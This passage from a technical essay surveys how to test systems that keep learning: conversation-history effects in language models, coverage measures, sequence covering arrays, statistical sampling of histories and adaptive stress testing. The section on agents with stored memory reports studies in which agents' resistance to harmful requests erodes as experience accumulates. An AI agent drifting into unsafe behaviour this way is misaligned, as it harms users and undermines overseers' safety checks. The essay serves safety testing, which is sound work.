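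Li, Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' earlier replies caused some of the loss. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model produce its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by just 0.027. To check that shorter text did not explain the change, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of each original reply. In a sample of 264 conversations, the short and long replacements had almost the same effect.

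The average change was small because gains and losses partly cancelled out. Among the 1,924 conversations that the researchers marked as either right or wrong, the edit changed about a quarter of the outcomes, with 303 going from wrong to right and 195 from right to wrong. It improved performance on issuing commands to other software but reduced it on code, where earlier drafts may be useful. Chance contributed to some of these changes. When the researchers edited single replies and repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

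For a tester, the quarter of outcomes that changed matters more than the average gain. A team that measured only the average, which rose by under three points, could conclude that earlier replies hardly affect the system, even though many users would get a different result. The experiment varies only the content of the model's replies and keeps the user's messages in the same order, so it is more direct evidence for the effect of history than for the effect of order.

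Other experiments show how much the effect depends on the model and the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use earlier evidence after a long conversation. GPT-5 kept 94% of the answers it had got right at the start. It scored 3.4% on the paper's measure of degradation, while the open models in the comparison scored at least 43.1%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) used training to raise the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions. This suggests that the losses are not a fixed property of language models, although a model can become more accurate in conversations and still depend on the order of the inputs.

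Some measured losses also have causes other than history. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, but the later questions may have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined systems that search for documents before they answer. Most did worse when the question arrived in pieces, with or without the search, but part of the loss occurred because the search returned different documents for a partial question. One combination of method and dataset did better with the split question.

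### Agents with stored memory

An agent's memory can affect its behaviour long after the session that produced it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave several language models a memory of past successes and failures and compared them with the same models without one. Unsafe behaviour appeared only with the memory. The paper concludes that specific incidents in an agent's experience can trigger the change, whereas safety declined cumulatively in agents that retrained their own models. If specific incidents are enough, a tester can't judge an agent's safety by counting how many tasks it has completed.

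*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents in a simulated household as they stored experience from harmless tasks. Every 20 steps, the researchers tried to make the agents do something harmful and recorded the success rate. The rate rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs, safety continued to decline beyond 800 steps. A test that ended on the plateau would have missed this later decline.

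These comparisons show that accumulated experience can change an agent's behaviour, but the same experiences in another order might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give identical agents the same stored experiences in different sequences and then make the same requests. Changing the order of an agent's tasks is a slightly different experiment, because what the agent stores after one task can change how it does the next and therefore what it stores afterwards.

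*Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) trained several memory methods on mathematics, science and code in three of the six possible orders, using the same four-billion-parameter language model. The paper's own method had the highest average score after all three. This suggests that a developer could choose that method without knowing the order in advance. But a method can rank first after every order even if its scores vary, so the result does not show that the agent would behave the same way after each one.

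## What coverage measures count and what they miss

A team that cannot test every input history still has to decide when it has tested enough. Teams usually rely on coverage measures, but a full score means only that the tests reached every item the measure counts. For a system that keeps learning, the team would also need to know how many of the possible learned states its tests have reached.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

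Structural coverage measures count the parts of a program's code that run during testing. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran. Decision coverage requires the tests to produce both outcomes at each point where the program chooses between branches. A decision may depend on several conditions, so a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, developers have to reach full MC/DC if a failure could be catastrophic.

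A perceptron, for example, can easily meet this requirement. Suppose its update is a single line of code: "if the label is yes and the answer was no, add the inputs to the weights". The table shows a copy with starting weights (0, 0) processing three examples.

| Example | Is the label "yes"? | Was the answer "no"? | Update? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), labelled "yes" | true | true | yes | (2, 1) |
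| (1, 2), labelled "yes" | true | false | no | (2, 1) |
| (−1, −1), labelled "no" | false | true | no | (2, 1) |

The first and second rows differ only in the condition about the answer, and their outcomes differ. The first and third rows differ only in the condition about the label, and their outcomes also differ. Three examples are therefore enough for full MC/DC of the update. They also run every statement and make the perceptron answer both "yes" and "no". But the weights take only two settings, (0, 0) and (2, 1). If each weight occupies 8 bits, there are 65,536 possible settings, so a suite with a perfect coverage score reaches about 0.003% of them.

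Swapping the first two examples would leave the score perfect but change the model's answer to the query (1, −1), as with copies A and B.

In most programs, different behaviour means that different code has run, so it is useful to measure how much of the code the tests have run. In a learner, the same few statements run whatever the weights are. A network with a billion weights may use the same multiplication loop as one with ten, and a single input can run every line of that loop. Full coverage is still worth having, because it means that every branch of the update rule ran during testing. But it covers only the code for f and U, and the learner's behaviour also depends on s.

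### Neuron coverage in frozen networks

Researchers who test neural networks noticed the same weakness and began to count neurons instead of statements. A neuron combines its inputs using weights and passes on the result. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

The value of neuron coverage as a guide to finding faults is doubtful. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage revealed fewer defects and looked less like natural inputs. Researchers have continued to work on such measures, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes versions for recurrent networks, transformers and reinforcement learning agents. Some of these measure "state coverage", but "state" has several meanings. For a recurrent network, which carries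 information from one item in a sequence to the next, it can mean the range of values in the network's internal memory. For a reinforcement learning agent, it usually means the situation the agent is in, such as a vehicle's position and speed.

Coverage measures don't help much once the weights can change. The perceptron has a single neuron, so one input that produces a "yes" gives it full neuron coverage, whether its weights are (2, 1) or (1, 2). A score measured before an update applies only to the old weights.

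### Two techniques that the FAA study lacked

Wilkinson and colleagues used an adaptive flight controller as an example to identify which objectives of the aviation standard would be harder to meet if the software learns. Some were probably no harder, such as following coding standards or keeping programs from interfering with one another. Most of the harder ones required evidence about every state the controller might learn. Even checking that the software never runs out of time or memory becomes harder, because the worst case may occur in a learned state that no test has reached.

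Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that certification based mainly on testing would probably fail, because the parameter values are unlimited and there are no expected outputs. They called the difficulty "insuperable unless guided by analysis". They proposed that engineers first state the required safety properties mathematically, then constrain the design so that it has them, and prove that it does. Tests would play a smaller part, alongside monitors that check the system in flight. This was the view of researchers at Honeywell and NASA, not FAA policy. They based it on one example controller and did not have the resources to finish their table of objectives.

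A system that accepts infinitely many values can sometimes be tested with only a few. A thermostat may receive any temperature within a range, but if its code turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise, a tester needs little more than one value on each side of the boundary and one at it. The comparison in the code shows where each equivalence class begins and ends. Wilkinson and colleagues reported two missing techniques, one for dividing learned states into similar classes and one for measuring how many of those classes a test suite had reached.

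The perceptron shows why the classes are hard to find. It answers "yes" to the query (1, −1) whenever the first weight is greater than the second, so for that query alone, one weight setting that gives "yes" and one that gives "no" can represent all the others. Each query in a new direction splits some of these classes further. With two weights, 100 queries produce about 200 classes, which a tester could manage, but with ten weights they can produce about 3.8 trillion.

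Learning can also separate two states that were in the same class. Suppose one copy has weights (2, 1) and another has (5, 1), so both answer "yes" to (1, −1). Both then receive the example (−1, 2), labelled "yes". The first copy's sum is 0 and the second's is −3, so both wrongly answer "no" and add the example to their weights. The first copy moves to (1, 3) and now answers "no" to (1, −1). The second moves to (4, 3) and still answers "yes". Useful classes would therefore have to group states that give the same outputs both now and after any sequence of further updates.

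Wilkinson and colleagues list continuity as one basis for defining the classes, so that each class contains nearby settings with similar outputs. This might suit a controller whose outputs vary smoothly with its parameters, although they add that defining the classes takes detailed knowledge of the application. It does not help with the perceptron near a dividing line, where a tiny change in one weight can reverse the answer.

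### Later measures of state coverage

Part of what the FAA study wanted now exists for frozen models. *DeepCover* (2024) groups the internal states of a recurrent network into a smaller state machine, and then measures how much of that machine a test suite visits. One of its scores uses pairs, each consisting of a group of final states and the label that the network predicts there:

coverage = (pairs that both the training data and the tests produce) / (pairs that the training data produces)

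The groups are a kind of equivalence class, and the score is a kind of state coverage. But the denominator includes only pairs that occurred in training, so a dangerous state that the network could reach, but that no training sequence led to, would not count as missing. The states are also limited to those a network passes through while reading one sequence with its weights fixed.

Language model agents present a different difficulty, because their states include text of any length. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines an agent's state by its position in the workflow, variables such as tool outputs and counters, and a fixed window of the conversation. It then reduces these states to a simpler, finite set and calculates

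coverage = 1 − e^(−d/λ)

where d is the number of distinct simplified states that the tests have reached and λ is the number expected for that type of agent. *AgentAssay* uses this formula because the number of possible states has no fixed ceiling, so there is no natural total to divide by.

Suppose a team expects 50 states. Reaching 50 gives a score of 63%, reaching 100 gives 86%, and reaching 230 gives 99%. If the agent can reach 10,000 simplified states, the team scores 99% after seeing only 2.3% of them. The score is useful for comparing two suites for the same agent, since the one that reaches more distinct states scores higher. The team cannot use it to determine what share of the states a suite has missed unless someone already knows roughly how many states there are.

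Neither measure is enough for a learner whose weights change. A tester would also need classes whose members still share a class after the same update, and a way to count the classes that real histories can reach.

### Covering every short ordering

Some coverage measures count orderings directly, which is closer to the problem of histories. A team that cannot test every ordering of all its events may still be able to test every ordering of any three. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example with four events, a, b, c and d. Testing all their full orderings would take 24 tests, but these six are enough to put any three of the events in every possible order:

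| Test | Three-event orderings it contains |
|---|---|
| adbc | adb, adc, abc, dbc |
| bacd | bac, bad, bcd, acd |
| bdca | bdc, bda, bca, dca |
| cabd | cab, cad, cbd, abd |
| cdba | cdb, cda, cba, dba |
| dacb | dac, dab, dcb, acb |

The three events do not have to be adjacent. The test "adbc" contains "abc" because a comes before b and b before c, even though d comes between a and b. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 three-event orderings to cover, and each appears in the table exactly once.

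Testers call such a suite a sequence covering array. *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) gives the lower limit on its size. Any three events have six possible orders, and each test can run them in only one, so a suite that covers every order needs at least six tests. Two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair, because a tester can run all the events in any order and then in reverse.

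This could have helped in Li, Lin and colleagues' experiment, which trained on four types of road and found that the type that came first mattered most. Each of the four letters comes first in at least one of NIST's tests, so a team that assigned a road type to each letter would have found the 21-metre failure with a quarter of the training sequences.

The savings grow quickly with the number of events. The suite sizes in the table come from NIST's library, except the one for four-event orderings of 80 events. That one comes from *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012), which introduced the method to software testing.

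| Events | Full orderings | Tests for every three-event ordering | Tests for every four-event ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 134 |
| 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | 34 | 214 |
| 80 | 7.2 × 10¹¹⁸ | 42 | 264 |

Kuhn and colleagues explain why the suites stay small. A randomly chosen test has a one in six chance of containing any given three-event ordering, so on average it covers a sixth of the orderings not yet covered. At least one test must match or exceed that average. If the tester always picks the best available test, at most n(n − 1)(n − 2) × (5/6)ᵏ orderings remain after k tests, where n is the number of events. When that figure falls below one, no orderings remain. This takes at most 37 tests for ten events and 76 for 100 events, so the limit only about doubles when the number of events increases tenfold. In practice, a tester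 needs far fewer tests than these limits.

The number of tests stays small only if the orderings are short. A suite that covers every ordering of any ten events would need at least 10!, or about 3.6 million, tests.

*Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) lists smaller suites than NIST's. One covers every three-event ordering of ten events in nine tests instead of 14, and another does the same for 23 events in 12 tests instead of 24. A smaller suite has the same coverage score but may test less of what the score doesn't count. With nine tests and ten events, for example, at least one event never comes first. A team training a model on ten types of road could therefore have complete three-event coverage and still miss a failure that occurs only when training starts with one particular type.

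### The evidence for testing short orderings

The method assumes that most order-related failures depend on only a few events. NIST bases this assumption on reviews of failure reports. When a sequence of events was involved, the failure usually happened because one event came before another, though not necessarily immediately before. For example, a device might fail if someone connects it after a second device.

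Kuhn and colleagues also describe a trial on a mission-critical system whose identity is confidential. An operator had to start a laptop, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices. These eight steps have 40,320 orderings, of which about 7,000 were possible and different enough to matter. Because someone had to connect the devices by hand, the team could run only a few tests. They started with a 12-test array for seven of the steps, but had to adjust it because half of the tests placed the scan before the application was open. The tests found several errors that depended on more than the order of two events, so a pair of tests in opposite orders would have missed them. Kuhn and colleagues don't report how many errors there were or compare the result with random orders.

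Adjusting an array to exclude impossible orders can be difficult. Chee and colleagues show that with certain rules, such as "b must come between a and c", even deciding whether any permitted ordering exists is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses of fault reports in which tests covering every pair of input values could detect over 70% of faults, and tests covering every combination of three could detect about 90%. In another study it cites, tests covering every combination of six could detect nearly all faults. Qin and colleagues also examined 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that suites covering more combinations of values tended to detect more faults.

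These figures cover settings that apply at the same time, such as a browser together with an operating system. They include no percentage for faults that depend on order. The fault reports also came from conventional software, where a programmer has usually written a few specific conditions that interact badly. In a learner, the effects of thousands of inputs can add up in the weights without any such condition in the code, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

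### Repeated inputs and other definitions of order

In the arrays described so far, each event occurs exactly once per test. This suits a list of devices to connect, but a learner may receive the same input many times, and each input may set several values at once.

*Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, by Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, accounts for both the combinations of input values and their order. One of its examples is a program that reads and writes a file, starting at either the beginning or the last position. Writing from the beginning fills the file, and a later write from the last position then triggers a fault. Six tests cover every pair of values for four settings. In their original order, the write from the last position comes before the write from the beginning, so the fault doesn't appear. Swapping those two tests exposes the fault, but the coverage of value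 combinations stays the same because the six inputs haven't changed.

They also prove that a suite includes every possible series of s combinations, with other inputs allowed in between, if and only if it contains s complete sets of combination tests, one after another. To cover every series of two, the tester can therefore run the six tests twice without a reset.

Testers can also define which orders count as the same. Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing*, let a tester describe groups of histories using automata, simple machines that accept some sequences and reject others. A suite has full coverage when it includes at least one history from every group that can occur. They point out that testers who use ordinary sequence coverage already treat some histories as equivalent. A tester who is satisfied once *a* has come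 before *b* assumes that whatever happened before, between and after them makes no difference to the fault.

To see how much the definition matters, they put four faults into a communication protocol and also tested for one in Moodle, a system for running online courses. They built suites of ten tests in three ways: at random, by maximising the number of ordered event series with gaps allowed, and by maximising the number without gaps. The table gives the chance that a suite would catch each fault.

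| Events that trigger the fault | Random | Gaps allowed | No gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender receives two acknowledgements in a row | 22% | 20% | 71% |
| Receiver sends a wrong acknowledgement, then a correct one | 73% | 64% | 99% |
| Sender receives two wrong acknowledgements, then receiver sends a correct one | 7% | 9% | 22% |
| Sender sends a message twice, then receives an acknowledgement | 82% | 81% | 98% |
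| Teacher adds an exam question, student submits the exam, teacher submits the question | 37% | 99% | 51% |

For the protocol, covering event orders with gaps was no better, or only slightly better, than choosing tests at random. In Moodle it was by far the best method. The protocol result is not surprising, because the researchers had designed those faults to depend on consecutive events. They do not claim that their criterion is better in general. To choose a suitable measure, a tester has to know roughly what kind of fault to expect.

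Elyasaf and colleagues also accept that a group may contain both passing and failing histories, so they treat each pass as evidence, not proof, that other histories in its group will pass. If they start with no information about a group and then see ten passes and no failures, they estimate an 11 in 12 chance that another history in the group will pass.

### A slow drift that covered orderings can miss

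Suppose a learner has one weight that starts at 0. Some inputs raise it by 0.1, others lower it by 0.1, and the system becomes dangerous when the weight reaches 1.0. Reaching 1.0 takes at least ten inputs that raise the weight, and more if any inputs lower it along the way.

In NIST's four-event example, suppose a and b raise the weight and c and d lower it. Each event occurs once per test, so the weight never rises above 0.2, and even testing all 24 orderings would miss the danger. With ten events that raise the weight and ten that lower it, the weight reaches 1.0 only if all ten upward events come first. This happens in one ordering in 184,756, so a suite of 22 tests would include it only by luck.

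Allowing repeated inputs does not solve the problem. Suppose the only inputs are "up" and "down", and the tester alternates them until each has occurred ten times. A series counts as covered even if other inputs come between its steps, so by the rule that Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker proved, these 20 inputs cover every possible series of ten, including ten "ups". But each "down" cancels the "up" before it, so the weight never exceeds 0.1.

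A measure that allows no gaps would require ten consecutive "ups", which would reveal the danger. But it would also require every other series of ten inputs, which is exhaustive testing for histories of that length. There are 1,024 such histories with two kinds of input and ten billion with ten kinds. If each push were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the tester would need series of 20, and the 1,024 histories would become more than a million.

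Anyone who has read this update rule would try pushing the weight in one direction, and would find the danger with a single test. A tester could also use the groups that Elyasaf and colleagues propose, and define one for "ten upward inputs in a row". A designer could avoid the problem by capping the weight at 0.9. These are good ideas, but they come from analysing the update rule, and a tester who relied on the coverage score would have no reason to look further. In a large network, a tester may also be unable to tell which inputs push the weights towards a harmful combination, because the effect of an input can depend on what the network has already learned.

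### Testing an expected result of learning

In scenario-based testing, Demougeot and colleagues choose particular histories to check that training data with property P₁ produces a model with property P₂. They do not try to cover every history.

This approach was tried on OCE, a prototype that assembles small applications from whatever software and devices are near its user. OCE detects the available components, proposes a way to connect them, and learns from whether the user accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Components can appear or disappear at any time, so OCE often has to apply preferences it learned earlier to a new situation.

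In one scenario, a user called Mary wants to book a meeting room. She can use text, voice or touch, and prefers voice. The voice component then disappears, so she uses text instead. When voice becomes available again, OCE should propose it.

The test has a learning phase and an evaluation phase. Each step of the learning phase lists the available components and the assembly that Mary would accept. OCE proposes an assembly, and the testing tool supplies the one Mary prefers as feedback, so OCE learns as it would in normal use. In the evaluation phase, the tool presents a new situation and scores OCE's proposal without giving that feedback, so that the test does not correct a fault it has just revealed.

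The tester also has to decide what counts as a good proposal. She can name one expected assembly, accept any of several, or require only that a certain component is present. This reduces the oracle problem, because she does not have to specify the whole correct model. Demougeot and colleagues, in their examples, score a proposal by its overlap with the expected assembly, which is the number of elements the two share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical assemblies score 1. Two assemblies with two connections each, one of them shared, would score 0.33.

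They report three cases and ran each scenario 100 times:

| What OCE should have learned | Learning steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To propose a preferred component again when it returns | 2 | Expected assembly in about 90 runs |
| To use two components together when the user prefers them as a pair | 4 | Score of 0.33 in about 90 runs |
| To remember preferences in three rooms of a home, despite small changes | 3 | Expected assemblies in about 90% of runs |

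The researchers attribute the remaining runs to OCE's 10% chance of exploring an alternative. Exploration led to a worse proposal in the first and third cases, but to the right one in the second. In the second case, the user preferred the room's speaker with an ordinary keyboard, and the phone's speaker with the phone's virtual keyboard. When the virtual keyboard was no longer available, OCE usually still proposed the phone's speaker. The researchers suggest OCE may have failed to generalise from what it had learned. A tester who ran this scenario only once would have had about a 10% chance of seeing the correct answer and missing the fault.

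The team needed a history of only four learning steps to find this failure. Wider testing also revealed defects in how OCE used feedback, and its developers corrected them. Each scenario specifies what the user preferred and what OCE should therefore do, so a failed test is easier to interpret than a low coverage score, although it still does not locate the error in the code.

The 100 repetitions all use the same history, so they measure the effect of chance, not order. The four learning steps in the second case could come in 24 orders. A tester could use NIST's six-test array to choose six of these orders, run each 100 times, for 600 runs in total, and see whether OCE still makes the same mistake.

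Demougeot and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to design the scenarios by hand and can easily overlook important ones. Their process does not measure how well the scenarios cover the situations the program might encounter, so the tester has to decide when there are enough.

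## What a random sample or a search of histories can show

A tester who cannot run every history can draw some at random and see how many fail. This is the main reply to the counting argument, because the number of tests she needs depends on how rare a failure she wants to rule out, not on how many histories exist.

### The 46,000-history calculation

Let p be the probability that a history drawn at random from normal use makes the system fail. One such history passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent histories all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the tester wants to show that p is below 1 in 10,000. She needs enough histories that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass them all no more than 1% of the time:

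(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050

If 46,050 independent histories run without a failure, a tester can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 fail. This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of histories. A computer that would need 3.2 million years to run all 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps could run this sample in a twentieth of a second. If each history were a ten-minute flight simulation, the sample would take one computer about 320 days, or 320 computers about one day.

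The result limits only the share of histories that fail, so the number that fail can still be large. If all 10²⁰ histories are equally likely, as many as 10¹⁶ could fail. Moore's combination lock, with one dangerous combination in 10²⁰, would almost certainly pass. That is the correct result if people enter combinations at random, because they would almost never open the lock.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real use of this method. A utility company wanted to show that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. By the same formula, that takes 4,603 demands without a failure, and the company planned to run 5,000 on a simulator whose demands both sides accepted as representative. The calculation treats successive demands as independent, which seemed reasonable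 because demands are far apart and the system probably keeps no memory of earlier ones after a restart. An online learner does keep such a memory, so its tester has to treat a whole history, starting from a fresh copy, as a single demand.

If a system fails a test, engineers fix the fault and try again, but repeating the same test makes it too easy to pass. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 in a row, so it will eventually pass if the team keeps trying. Littlewood and Wright therefore count earlier failures when setting the length of the next test. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, they require 5,635 more demands without a failure, compared with 4,602 for a system that has not failed. They assume that the repair adds no new fault. This is a stronger assumption for a system that keeps learning, because changing its update rule can alter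 the state that every history leads to, including histories that passed.

### Very low failure rates

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the system. It may be enough for a mail filter, but aircraft requirements are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The table gives the average time until a system that just meets this limit first fails.

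| Copies under test | Average time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A claim with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 times as long. Extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program doesn't help either. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to one experimental program and estimated that it would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, but if a system gets one a month and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

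In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system would keep working. Suppose an assessor starts with no information about the failure rate and then sees n histories pass. The probability that the next m will also pass is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. So after a billion hours without a failure, which would take one copy about 114,000 years, the chance of another billion without one is only even. An assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next million histories will pass needs to have seen about 99 million pass. This is far more than the 46,050 histories in the earlier test, which gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is low, not that there will be no failures. Strong evidence from outside the test, such as a proof about the design, would reduce the amount of testing needed.

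### One history counts as one test

The examples so far treat each history as one independent test. Testers can easily overcount the independent tests they run on a learner. Suppose one copy in 20 picks up a dangerous habit in its first week, and the other 19 never do. A tester who puts 46,050 inputs through a single copy has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If she sees none and counts each input as a test, she will claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Running 90 fresh copies for a week each would give her a 99% chance of seeing the habit.

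Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Conservative Bayesian methods partly address this. The assessor states only the beliefs she is prepared to defend, such as how sure she is that the tests are independent. The method then finds the least favourable result across all sets of prior beliefs consistent with those she stated.

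*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, reports that with these methods, more testing without a failure eventually lowers confidence in the system under some conditions. As a simplified example, suppose the requirement is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs fail, averaged over all copies. An assessor is 99% sure that failures are independent and affect 1 input in 20,000, which would meet the requirement. She gives a 1% chance that one copy in 1,000 fails on every input and the rest never fail. The average would then be 1 in 1,000, which is too high. She tests one copy and sees no failures.

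| Inputs without a failure | Probability that the system meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 46,050 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 40% |

If failures were independent, a copy would have a 10% chance of getting through 46,050 inputs without one. If failures occurred only in certain copies, the chance would be 99.9%. A long run of successes therefore makes the second possibility more likely. Finding out whether other copies fail requires testing fresh copies rather than giving the same copy more inputs. If the second possibility were true, about one in 1,000 fresh copies would fail immediately.

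*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with a range of prior beliefs. It models failures as a Bernoulli process, in which every trial is independent and has the same chance of failing. This model can fit trials that each run a whole input history on a fresh copy of the learner, but it generally does not fit successive inputs to a single copy.

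### When outputs change later inputs

A team might sample histories from normal use by replaying its logs. But a learner's outputs often affect what it receives next, so a log made with one version may not be a history that another version could have. Suppose a music service learns from what people play. If a new version recommends jazz where the old one recommended rock, the listener may choose a different song, and the rest of the old log would then not match what the new version receives.

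The probability of each history therefore depends on f and U as well as on the users. For conversations with a language model, *TRACE* (2026) expresses the chance of an unsafe reply at a given turn as an average over the conversations that the model itself would have produced by that turn. A team that averages over conversations with a different model can get the wrong estimate even with an unlimited sample.

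The usual remedy is to simulate the users or surroundings so that they respond to each output. For example, the tool that tested OCE supplied the component assembly that Mary would have preferred to the one proposed. But the resulting claim is about simulated users. If real listeners react differently to jazz than simulated ones, running ten times as many simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

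### Longer use, different copies and hostile users

Tests of 10,000 steps give no evidence about step 10,001 unless the tester assumes something that connects them. For frozen software in stable conditions, the tester might assume that each input has the same chance of causing a failure. But a learner may still be changing at step 10,000, just as the household agents' safety continued to decline beyond 800 steps. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately at each time of interest, starting from a random state that the system could be in by then. They considered this even less feasible than the tests in their table.

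This also limits the benefit of testing many copies at once. Running 10,000 copies of a frozen program for an hour each provides 10,000 hours of evidence, but if the program learns, it provides 10,000 samples of the first hour and none of the second. A team could avoid relying on untested lengths by resetting each copy before its history exceeds the longest in the sample, but the copy would lose what it had learned.

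A guarantee for each step helps, but it weakens quickly over a long history. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a lower limit on the chance that any one turn of a conversation is safe. If that limit is 99%, multiplying it across 100 turns gives a lower limit of only 37% on the chance that all of them are safe. The paper obtains tighter limits only by adding assumptions about how conversations move between topics or styles and how the margin of safety changes.

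Copies in service also diverge as they learn from different users. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average, so in a fleet of a million vehicles it allows 100 to fail. These could all belong to people who drive on ice every day, for whom the risk would be much higher. A tester who thinks of this group can sample it separately, but she needs another 46,050 histories to make the same claim about it.

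Random sampling gives no protection against someone who chooses inputs to cause a failure. A sample of 46,050 histories has about five chances in 10¹⁶ of opening the 20-step combination lock, but an attacker who has read the combination in the code opens it on the first try. Test suites that cover every short ordering have the same weakness if the attack needs a longer one. Conservative Bayesian methods also have it, because they estimate how often failures occur in the kind of use the tests represent.

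### Searching for a failing history

A tester can search for failures by using the result of each run to choose the next. This works well when a score shows whether she is getting closer to one. For example, the learner described earlier has a single weight that rises or falls by 0.1 at each step, and it becomes dangerous when the weight reaches 1.0. If the tester scores each history by the final weight, she can try "up" and "down" at every step, keep whichever raises the score, and reach 1.0 after ten steps and 20 trials. The combination lock gives no sign of progress, so searching it as a black box is no better than guessing.

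Jacklin and colleagues describe two search tools for learning flight controllers. In the first, the Automated Neural Flight Controller Test, an engineer sets a range and step size for each input and parameter and defines what counts as failure. The tool can simulate every combination on this grid, draw values at random, or use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the values that scored worst for safety. The last two options matter because ten parameters with ten values each would give ten billion combinations. The second tool, RASCLE, calculates which small change in conditions would reduce the aircraft's stability fastest, moves in that direction and repeats. Jacklin and colleagues do not report how many failures the tools found, and they note that simulated tests can reveal problems but cannot guarantee there are none.

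Adaptive stress testing applies this idea to sequences. A simulator runs the system together with its surroundings, and a search program chooses what the surroundings do at each step, such as how another pilot turns. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, score each run as follows:

- at each step, add the logarithm of the probability of the chosen event;
- if the run ends in a failure, add a fixed bonus;
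- if it ends without one, subtract the distance by which it missed, such as the closest approach of two aircraft.

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the search favours the most likely of the failures it finds. This matters because an unrestricted search could almost always cause a collision, for example by making one car swerve into another at the last moment.

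Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The search builds a branching record of partial histories. It spends more runs on branches that have scored well, but still tries less explored ones in case they are better. The search had no access to the prototype's internal state, so it controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always recreated the same history. A tester can therefore search an online learner's histories without knowing how to interpret its weights, provided that she can reset and replay the learner exactly.

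The researchers defined a near-collision as aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random sampling found none in the same computing time. Some failures required very unusual flying, but others revealed a weakness in the design. In one three-aircraft case, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

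The 18% measures how often the search succeeded, not how often the system fails. In a separate test of almost six million simulated encounters, a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. ACAS X does not learn from one flight to the next, and Lee and colleagues limited each encounter to 50 steps. Their results show that guided search can find rare sequences in a system with hidden memory, but a search covering months of learning would be much longer.

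Researchers searched for encounters in which the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 such encounters, and 39 in which TCAS failed but ACAS X did not. A team could use the same method to compare an online learner with a frozen copy of itself and find histories in which learning causes a failure.

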